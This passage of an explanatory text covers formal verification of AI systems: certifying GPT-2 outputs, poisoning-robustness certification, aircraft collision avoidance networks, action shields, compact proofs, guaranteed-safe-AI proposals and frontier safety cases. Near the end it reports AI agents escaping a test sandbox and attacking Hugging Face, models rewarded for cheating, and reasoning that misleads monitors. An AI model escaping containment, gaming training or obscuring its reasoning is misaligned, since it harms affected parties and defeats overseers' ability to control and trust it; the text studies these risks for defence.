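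The tools also contain mistakes. Eight of the 13, including the winner, gave at least one wrong answer or invalid counterexample. Some of these errors came from rounding, because many tools are designed for exact arithmetic while computers use a limited number of digits. The organisers can easily check a counterexample by running the network, but they can't directly check a claim that none exists. One tool reported that it had proved all 200 properties of the vision transformers, far more than any other, but it gave ten wrong answers elsewhere, so this result needs independent confirmation. The organisers hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check, which seL4 already has.

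A language model wrote much of the second-placed tool, and the organisers recorded no wrong answers from it. Its developers used Claude Code for two months, mostly with Opus 4.8. Such tools may become much easier to build, which makes independently checkable proofs more important.

### What has been proved about language models?

The results for language models are much more limited. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tries to certify that the most likely next token from the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 stays the same when the numbers representing the input change very slightly. It tests 50 examples for each size of change, such as 0.0005 or 0.001. Replacing even one word would normally change the input numbers far more.

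The method also uses a safety multiplier. With a multiplier of 1.5, it certified two examples in which a targeted attack then changed the next token. The paper calls this a soundness violation. If the only evidence for a larger multiplier is that attacks fail, the certificate is closer to a test than a proof.

The sentence classifiers in the competition are a different kind of language system, in which a pretrained model converts a sentence into a short list of numbers and a network with 4,000 parameters classifies the list. One classifier detects whether someone is asking if they are talking to a robot. Each verification question covers a range of values for each number in the list, and these ranges include the lists for several rewordings of the same sentence. A proof covers the small network for every list within those ranges, but it doesn't cover the pretrained model, which might convert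 another rewording into a list outside them.

Other methods get a guarantee from how people train or use a model. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) considers an attacker who tampers with the training data. The developers divide the data into separate parts, train one model on each, and let the models vote on the next token. Suppose the leading token has 60 votes and the runner-up has 30. Each altered training example can affect only one model, so it can reduce the lead by at most two votes. After 14 alterations, the leading token is still ahead by at least two. This guarantee holds whatever happens inside the models, but it covers only this type of attack and requires many models instead of one.

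We can also study the probabilities of a model's outputs. *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (2025) treats text generation as a chain of random steps and checks claims about how likely certain texts are. This avoids analysing the weights, but the number of possible texts grows quickly with length. GPT-2 has 50,257 possible tokens, so five steps can produce about 3 × 10^23 continuations of a single prompt.

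No proof of this kind comes close to showing that a current commercial model will never give dangerous advice. Such models are far larger than GPT-2, and nobody has a formal definition of dangerous advice that covers every possible conversation.

### Three ways to avoid a collision

Aircraft collision avoidance is one of the few tasks for which engineers have used hand-written rules, a computed table and neural networks. TCAS II, the present system on most airliners, uses rules. It divides the distance to another aircraft by their closing speed to estimate the time left before they meet. If two aircraft are five nautical miles apart and closing at 600 knots, they have 30 seconds. At high altitude, this is short enough for TCAS to tell the pilots to climb or descend if the aircraft are also too close vertically.

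In the early 1990s, Nancy Leveson and colleagues wrote a formal specification of these rules in a notation that aviation experts could read. Other researchers then searched parts of it automatically. William Chan and colleagues, for example, found overlapping conditions, so the specification gave more than one answer for the same situation. Galliers recommended this kind of check, and it worked on a real safety system.

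However, neither readable rules nor these checks prevented a more serious weakness in TCAS's rules for reversing its advice when an encounter develops badly. In July 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany, killing 71 people. TCAS had told one crew to climb and the other to descend, but an air traffic controller told the first crew to descend, and they obeyed him. TCAS didn't reverse its advice because the two descending aircraft stayed too close to each other in altitude. Engineers changed the reversal rules in a later version.

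ACAS X, the planned successor, replaces most of the hand-written logic with a table. Its designers describe how aircraft are likely to move and assign a penalty to each outcome. A computer then fills the table with the advice that has the lowest expected penalty in each situation. Suppose the penalty is 1,000 for a collision and 10 for an alert. If an alert would reduce the risk of collision from 3% to 0.5%, it lowers the expected penalty from 30 to 15, so the advice is to alert. If an alert would reduce the risk from 0.8% to 0.1%, it raises the expected penalty from 8 to 11, so the advice is to wait.

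People can read and debate these costs, but the table has too many entries for anyone to read. Jean-Baptiste Jeannin and colleagues (2015) checked an early version of the table against a separate proof. They proved when each piece of advice is safe, given assumptions about how both aircraft move, and found situations in which the table's advice fell outside the region they had proved safe. The developers could then investigate these cases before the system entered service.

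The table for ACAS Xu, the version for unmanned aircraft, took up over two gigabytes, too much for some aircraft computers. Researchers trained 45 small networks to imitate it, which together take up under three megabytes. Each network has 300 ReLU units. It takes five numbers describing the positions and speeds of the two aircraft and scores five options: no alert, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right.

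Katz and colleagues proved several properties of these prototype networks. For example, they showed that a network always outputs "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away, and never when it is close and on a collision course. Some of the original checks took days and others never finished. By 2026, according to Ladner and colleagues, three tools could answer each of the 186 standard questions within about two minutes.

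Most of the 47 refutations are about the same property, that "clear of conflict" should never get the worst score when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. Breaking it is more likely to cause an unnecessary turn than a collision. But in 2019, Kyle Julian and colleagues trained networks for a simplified vertical system and compared them with safe regions like Jeannin's. They found thousands of cases where the networks gave unsafe advice.

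In this example, the least readable system was not the hardest to check. A network with five inputs and 300 units is small enough for a computer to check across a continuous range of situations, which reading and testing cannot do. But these networks are tiny, and their inputs are physical quantities. Researchers also asked different questions about the three systems, so the number of errors they found doesn't show which is safest. Most of the network proofs cover only one piece of advice at a time. Proving that two aircraft never collide would also require proofs about the whole sequence of advice, the sensors and the pilots' responses.

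### Behaviour, representation and goals

Nearly all of these proofs about networks are about inputs and outputs. The first chapter's two loan networks work differently, but we could prove that each refuses every applicant without a steady income. Such a proof doesn't show what a neuron represents or whether the network follows the lender's reasoning.

A property is fairly easy to state when the inputs have known meanings. For example, "the other aircraft is far away" can be written as a range of distances. But nobody can describe all pictures of pedestrians as ranges of pixel values, so researchers start from a picture that a person has labelled and prove that small changes to it don't affect the network's answer. The proof would still be valid if the network had learned to recognise pavements instead of pedestrians.

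It is even harder to state a network's goal. A logical planner is a program that searches for a series of actions to reach a goal, which its programmer writes as a formula. We can therefore prove that the planner only returns plans that satisfy the formula, although the formula's symbols must still correspond correctly to things in the world. In a trained network, we usually don't know which activations represent a goal, or whether any do, so we have no formal statement to prove.

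Suppose a delivery robot stays on the pavement in every situation that a proof covers. It may have learned to avoid roads, or it may have learned to follow pedestrians. The difference could matter on an empty street if the proof doesn't cover empty streets. If the proof covers every situation the robot can meet, we don't need to know the reason to be sure that it will stay on the pavement. (We may still have chosen the wrong property, which the next chapter discusses.)

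Researchers can sometimes prove claims about a mechanism as well. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) replaces part of a GPT-2 model with a short symbolic program for choosing quotation marks, then adjusts the model around it. A solver (a program that searches for proofs and counterexamples) confirmed that the resulting circuit gives the same answers as the program on 1,280 prompts, and that each of its three connections is necessary. The researchers knew what the mechanism was supposed to do because they had inserted it, and the paper states that the result doesn't verify the original GPT-2.

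## Does verifying an AI system require understanding it?

A proof that a system meets its specification is useful only if the specification is right and its terms refer to the right things. Checking each of these conditions requires people to understand something different. Suppose the lender's specification is that no applicant without a steady income gets a loan.

- **Proving that the system meets the specification.** We can prove this for both loan networks in the first chapter, including the one whose neurons correspond to nothing a lender would recognise.
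- **Checking that the specification expresses what people want.** A system that refuses everyone also meets this specification. So does one that turns away a retired applicant with large savings, whom the lender might be happy to accept.
- **Checking that the terms correspond to the world.** To the system, "steady income" is just a 1 or a 0. Someone has to find out who enters it and on what evidence.

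Proving that a system meets its specification doesn't require the system to be readable, although readability may make the proof easier to find. People do need to be able to read the specification to check what it expresses, and they need to know what the system's inputs and outputs represent in the world to check the specification's terms.

Verification does require understanding part of the network if the specification mentions something inside it, such as "the network never plans to deceive its user", because the specification's terms can't be checked otherwise. The same was true of the goals in the previous chapter.

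### Proofs that nobody has read

Some mathematical proofs are far too long for anyone to read. In 2016, Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used a computer to work out whether we can colour every positive whole number red or blue so that no three numbers with a² + b² = c² all have the same colour. For example, 3, 4 and 5 can't all be red. They showed that this is possible for the numbers up to 7,824 but not up to 7,825.

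A program can easily check that a colouring up to 7,824 works by looking at every triple. A proof that no colouring works up to 7,825 has to rule out 2^7825 possibilities, a number with 2,356 digits. The researchers translated the problem into logic, using a true-or-false variable for each number to represent whether it is red. Each triple gives two conditions, that at least one of its numbers is red and that at least one is not. Solvers running on 800 processor cores took about two days to show that no colouring meets all the conditions, and the proof took up almost 200 terabytes.

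Another program checked the proof step by step, so we can be confident in the result without reading the proof. But it gives no simple reason why the limit is 7,825. It works through an enormous number of cases to show that, however we colour the smaller numbers, one triple stops 7,825 from being red and another stops it from being blue.

Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued in 1979 that such proofs would convince nobody. (This is a different Lipton from the one in the first chapter.) They thought mathematicians come to trust a theorem because colleagues read its proof, discuss it and use the theorem in their own work, and that nobody would do this for long, dull proofs about programs. Automatic checking largely resolves this objection. People have to trust the checker, but it can be small enough to examine, and others can write their own checkers to confirm the result.

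The same approach works when an AI system writes the proof. In August 2026, OpenAI released solutions to ten open problems, with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. According to Quartz (2026), the proofs contained no uses of "sorry", which marks an unproved step in Lean. In October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results had Lean versions. The day after publication, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error in a proof and revised fourteen others. Lean would reject a proof step with the wrong sign.

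Someone still has to read the statement of the theorem. In Lean's natural numbers, subtracting a larger number from a smaller one gives 0, so 3 − 5 + 5 equals 5, not 3. A person who forgets this can write a statement that looks like ordinary arithmetic but means something else. Lean will accept a correct proof of it, because Lean cannot check whether the statement matches what the person meant.

Mathematicians also want to know why a theorem is true. The independent group of mathematicians that OpenAI consulted said that machine-written arguments don't remove the need for human understanding, and asked for funding to help researchers understand the results and build on them (Exame, *OpenAI divulga 722 manuscritos matemáticos criados por IA ainda não lançada*, 2026). Someone who only needs to know that a program won't crash may not care why it won't.

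In 1997, George Necula proposed "proof-carrying code", in which a supplier attaches a safety proof to a program and the customer's computer checks the proof before running the program. An opaque AI system could write both the program and the proof, and the customer wouldn't have to trust the AI system. However, the customer would still need a formal statement of what "safe" means.

### Checking each action

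We can sometimes guarantee that a system meets its specification without proving anything about its neural network. A shield is a logical component that checks each action the network proposes and blocks or replaces any that could break the specification. Mohammed Alshiekh and colleagues developed this method in 2018 for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. Marra and colleagues distinguish encouraging a system to follow a rule from enforcing the rule. Penalties during training only encourage safe behaviour, whereas a shield can enforce it. A shield can also operate during training, when a robot might otherwise try something dangerous.

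Suppose a warehouse robot is approaching a line that it must not cross. At each step, it can keep its speed or change it by 1, and then it moves a number of metres equal to its speed. A shield that checks only the robot's next position can't always keep it from crossing. If the robot is 6 metres from the line with a speed of 3, the shield will let it accelerate to 4, because it will still be 2 metres short. But the lowest speed it can then choose is 3, so it will cross the line on the next step.

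A better shield allows a speed only if the robot would still have room to stop. If the robot moves at speed v and then slows down as quickly as possible, it travels v + (v − 1) + … + 1 metres, which equals v(v + 1)/2. The distance is 10 metres for a speed of 4, 6 metres for a speed of 3, and 3 metres for a speed of 2. At 6 metres from the line, the shield blocks 4 but allows 3. At 3 metres, it makes the robot slow to 2 and then 1, so the robot stops at the line.

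After any move that the shield allows, the robot can safely slow down by 1, so it always has a safe option. This proves that the robot never crosses the line, provided it starts with enough room to stop. The proof holds for any network, even one that has a trillion weights or chooses speeds at random.

But the proof does depend on the distance sensor being accurate. Suppose the sensor always reads 1 metre too high, and the robot is really 5 metres away with a speed of 3. The sensor reads 6, so the shield allows another step at 3. The robot is now 2 metres away, but the sensor reads 3, so the shield allows a speed of 2. The robot reaches the line at that speed and can't stop in time. A wet floor that makes braking slower could have the same effect.

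Marra and colleagues note that a shield's guarantee depends on such assumptions about perception and the environment. If engineers know that the sensor is never wrong by more than 1 metre, they can subtract 1 metre from every reading. But this wouldn't help if the robot uses a camera and its neural network sometimes fails to recognise the line. The network might also have learned a reasoning shortcut, so that its symbols don't mean what the shield's designer intended. Under uncertainty, a shield may be able to offer only a probability of safety, and planning further ahead can take much more computation.

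Shields also need rules that a program can check. A shield for a software agent can block attempts to change files outside a certain folder, because the operating system defines which files those are. A rule against misleading the user is much harder to write, because the same sentence may mislead one person and inform another.

### How understanding shortens a proof

Understanding how a network works can save a lot of computation when we want to prove something about the network itself. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues tested this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), using 151 small transformers that had each learned to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63.

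There are nearly 17 million possible lists, few enough for a computer to test them all. Such a test counts as a proof of the model's accuracy, and it requires no understanding of how the model works. But there are about 10^36 possible lists of 20 numbers, too many to test in practice.

The researchers found that the transformers use a simple method. The attention mechanism gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as the number one below it, then copies the numbers in proportion to their weights. In the list 60, 61, 62, 63, about 71% of the attention goes to 63. If the other numbers are much smaller, 63 gets nearly all the attention.

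They used this knowledge to write shorter proofs that a model is correct on at least a certain share of lists:

| What the proof uses | Arithmetic operations | Average guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of every list | About 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| The separate paths through the model | About 34 million | 95.3% |
| A fuller account of the mechanism | About 2 million | 70.2% |

The proof in the middle row relies on a mathematical result about these models. To show that a model is correct on a list, it is enough to check simpler lists that contain only the largest number, the last number and one other number from the original. The program therefore has to consider combinations of three numbers instead of four.

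The shortest proof doesn't go through even these combinations. It uses the fact that the attention a number receives depends mainly on its size and hardly at all on the last number in the list. For the parts of the model that this account doesn't cover, the proof assumes the worst case. It also counts any case it can't settle as a mistake, so it guarantees an accuracy of only 70.2%, although the same models were correct on 99.92% of lists.

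A proof that assumes the worst case can greatly overstate a system's error. Suppose a calculation has 100 small errors, each either +0.01 or −0.01. If the signs are random, the errors mostly cancel and the total is typically about 0.1. A proof that can't rule out all the errors having the same sign must allow for a total of 1. Gross and colleagues ran into this problem when they simplified several parts of a model separately. The worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee useless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors cancel, which would limit this approach even for people who understand a network's main mechanism well.

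Their results also suggest a way to test explanations. Among proofs of similar length, the guarantees tended to be better for models that matched the researchers' description more closely. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes how to use such proofs to assess the accuracy and simplicity of any explanation of a mechanism, however researchers found it. Wilson Wu and colleagues (2024) used proofs to test explanations of networks that had learned a problem in algebra. They couldn't get a useful guarantee from earlier explanations. With a fuller explanation, they could guarantee at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks, in about a third of the time it took to test every input.

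These results are encouraging, but Gross and colleagues studied only one-layer transformers on a task with an obvious right answer. They also say that their proofs led to no qualitatively new insights about the models. Understanding the models made the proofs shorter, but the proofs gave weaker guarantees than testing every list.

### Using proofs to check an explanation

Verification can also help people understand a network, because it can check a circuit on every input in a region, such as all images close to a particular photograph, while ordinary tests check only a sample. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, do this with the verification tools from the previous chapter. They connect the circuit and the original network to the same input, then use the verifier to check whether the two outputs can ever differ by more than a set amount.

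Hadad and colleagues' method can also cover changes in the rest of the network. To test a circuit, researchers normally hold everything outside it at fixed values, such as zero or an average, but the choice of values can affect the result. Hadad and colleagues can prove that a circuit works for every combination of values that the other parts produce on inputs in a region. In their experiments on image models, circuits tested only on sample inputs stopped matching the network after even tiny changes to those inputs.

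But a proof that a circuit works doesn't show that it is the simplest explanation. Hadad and colleagues give an example with two yes/no inputs, x1 and x2, and six parts. The network outputs 1 if an odd number of parts output 1:

- One part outputs x2.
- Two parts output x1.
- Two parts output 1 when x1 and x2 differ.
- One part always outputs 0.

Each matching pair cancels out, so the network's output is always x2. The part that outputs x2 is enough by itself. The circuit made of that part and both x1 parts also works, and removing any one of the three parts breaks it. Removing both x1 parts together doesn't change the output, but someone who removes only one part at a time might think that all three are necessary. Another circuit, made of one x1 part and one part that detects a difference, also outputs x2.

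Such a proof identifies parts that are sufficient to reproduce the output, but people still have to work out what those parts represent.

### Proposals for AI with formal guarantees

Some researchers think formal proof should be the main way to control very capable AI. In *Provably safe systems* (2023), Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro call it the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence. They point out that checking a proof is much easier than finding one, so a powerful AI could do the hard work of writing programs and proofs while people rely on a simple checker. Even a system far more intelligent than its users can't produce a valid proof of something false.

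Tegmark and Omohundro hope AI will help extract what neural networks have learned and rewrite it as programs that are easier to verify. So far this has been possible only for small networks, as the seventh chapter showed. They also propose hardware that runs only programs with the required proofs, so that people don't have to rely on every developer to follow the rules voluntarily.

David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues (2024) set out a broader framework in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. It has three components:

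- A **world model** is a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect the world.
- A **safety specification** states which effects are acceptable.
- A **verifier** produces a proof that the system meets the specification, assuming the world model is right. The proof may only limit the probability of an unacceptable effect.

For the warehouse robot, the world model consists of the rules for changing speed and moving. The specification is that the robot doesn't cross the line, and the verifier is the argument about stopping distances. For a power grid, the world model would need to cover demand, weather and equipment failures, and the specification might limit the probability of a blackout. An assistant that can give medical advice, write software and negotiate contracts would need a far larger world model, including how people respond to what it tells them.

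The AI system in this framework can be a neural network that nobody understands, but the world model and the specification need to be readable because people have to examine them. The framework therefore moves much of the need for interpretability from the AI system to the description of its surroundings.

Tegmark and Omohundro expected AI to become good at finding proofs, and OpenAI's mathematical results suggest they were right. It is less clear that anyone can build the world models. The British research agency ARIA committed £59 million to Safeguarded AI, a programme led by Dalrymple that aims to develop such methods. But nobody has published a guarantee of this kind for a general-purpose AI system, and existing results cover much narrower systems, such as the aircraft systems in the previous chapter.

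### Can we model the world well enough?

The philosopher James Fetzer argued in 1988 that a proof can establish facts about an abstract program but not about the physical machine that runs it. A faulty chip can make a verified program fail, and no proof can rule out every physical fault. Defenders of formal verification replied that they had never claimed otherwise. They wanted proofs to remove errors from the program's design and expected engineers to use other methods for the hardware.

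John Fox made a related objection in 1993, which MIRI quotes in its discussion of transparency. Fox wrote that a guarantee is only as good as the specifier's ability to anticipate the conditions and hazards that may arise in use. This is hard even in a closed system, where designers can in principle know everything that affects performance. But real systems are all open to some degree, and designers can't monitor everything in a system's environment or predict every event. Fox added that testing and hazard analysis have the same weakness, because they also depend on people predicting what might happen. His objection is a reason to distrust strong guarantees, but it doesn't show that people would be safer without proofs.

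In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson applied such concerns to the newer proposals. One of his examples is proving that a strand of DNA can't harm people, which would require a very detailed model of the human body. No such model exists, and AI that is better at finding proofs wouldn't supply the biological knowledge needed to build one.

Nora Ammann, who co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, replied to critics in 2025. She accepts that any guarantee is relative to a world model, but argues that the model doesn't need to include every detail. The warehouse robot's designers don't need to know the floor's exact friction if they are confident it stays above some minimum. They can prove that the robot stops in time for every value above that minimum, and have it halt if it detects unexpected slipping.

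This reply works well for machines with a limited range of actions and a safe way to stop. It is less convincing for the DNA example. Engineers could usefully prove that a DNA-making machine refuses every sequence on a list of known pathogens. But the proof wouldn't cover dangerous sequences missing from the list, and one purpose of a guarantee is to protect people from threats they haven't foreseen.

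### Can we specify what we want?

Even with a perfect world model, someone would have to define the effects that the system must avoid. "Don't cause harm" is the natural choice, but whether an outcome is harmful depends on what we compare it with. If a lender refuses a creditworthy applicant, the applicant is no worse off than before applying, but is worse off than if the lender had treated them as it treats similar applicants.

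Sander Beckers, Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern defined harm formally in *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) by comparing the outcome with a default level of wellbeing. This answers the claim that harm is too vague for mathematics, but someone still has to choose the default. A verifier could prove that a lending system causes no harm under one default, even though the same system harms many people under another.

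Developers can also prove narrower, more clearly defined properties, as the aircraft researchers did. Several narrow guarantees may be more useful than one vague one. But they may leave some cases uncovered, and a very capable system is more likely to find actions that its developers didn't think to forbid.

People may also misread the specification, as most participants in the capture-the-flag experiments did when a specification allowed a losing plan. This weakens the idea that people can leave everything except the specification to machines. One could reply that a specification is at least much shorter than a neural network, and that software can help people check it.

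Researchers can also prove that a specification has the consequences they expect. After verifying the code of seL4, the operating-system kernel in the previous chapter, its developers proved that the kernel's specification prevents one program from changing another's data without permission. If that proof had failed, they would have learned that the specification was too weak. But this method can only test consequences that someone has thought of.

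These objections are strongest against proposals to guarantee that a general-purpose system will never do anything harmful, and much weaker against proofs about a particular machine with clear inputs, a limited set of actions and a well-understood environment. There, a proof can justify more confidence than a person could get by inspecting the system, even if the system is a neural network.

### What developers rely on in late 2026

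The most capable AI systems don't have such guarantees. Their developers have started to use safety cases, which come from other industries where failures can be disastrous. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. A safety case may include proofs, but it can also rely on tests, expert judgment and plans for responding to accidents.

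In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation, ideally a full safety case, before continuing any reinforcement learning run for the most advanced models. OpenAI called such cases an "aspirational north star" and conceded that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour emerges as models become more capable.

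The guidelines cover three kinds of protection. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, they are:

- **Alignment training**, which tries to make a model act as people intend. Developers should find and fix training tasks that reward cheating.
- **Containment**, which limits what a model can reach. Developers should have models attack their own sandboxes (isolated computing environments) to find weaknesses.
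- **Monitoring**, which looks for dangerous actions and can pause a training run automatically.

People also review the argument itself. 卜 reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* that another member of the team has to write a dissent that looks for weaknesses in the safety case, and the training team has to respond. Senior leaders then review the case, and any one of them can veto the training run. This is a sensible precaution, but a dissenter can also overlook a failure. OpenAI's guidelines also cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of the finished model.

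Like a shield, a sandbox restricts what a model can do without anyone having to understand the model. It also depends on assumptions, such as that the isolating software has no exploitable flaws. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, acknowledges that the incident showed why developers shouldn't rely on sandboxing alone. By then, OpenAI had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, or from internal use to release. It had also decided to train its most advanced models without live internet access, because it couldn't yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm.

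Monitoring depends more on understanding. OpenAI notes that a model is easier to monitor if it writes down its intention to cheat. The guidelines therefore recommend hiding a model's written reasoning from the automatic graders used in training, so that the model isn't rewarded for making its reasoning look innocent. But written reasoning can be incomplete or misleading (see the sixth chapter), so finding nothing suspicious in it is weaker evidence than a proof.

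OpenAI has since proposed requiring companies to show they have adequate safeguards before a model passes each agreed level of capability. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that the criteria for the first level would focus on how well people can monitor the models, because OpenAI has found that more capable models are harder to monitor. OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman also argue that even a fully aligned system could escape human control if its abilities went far beyond what people can understand.
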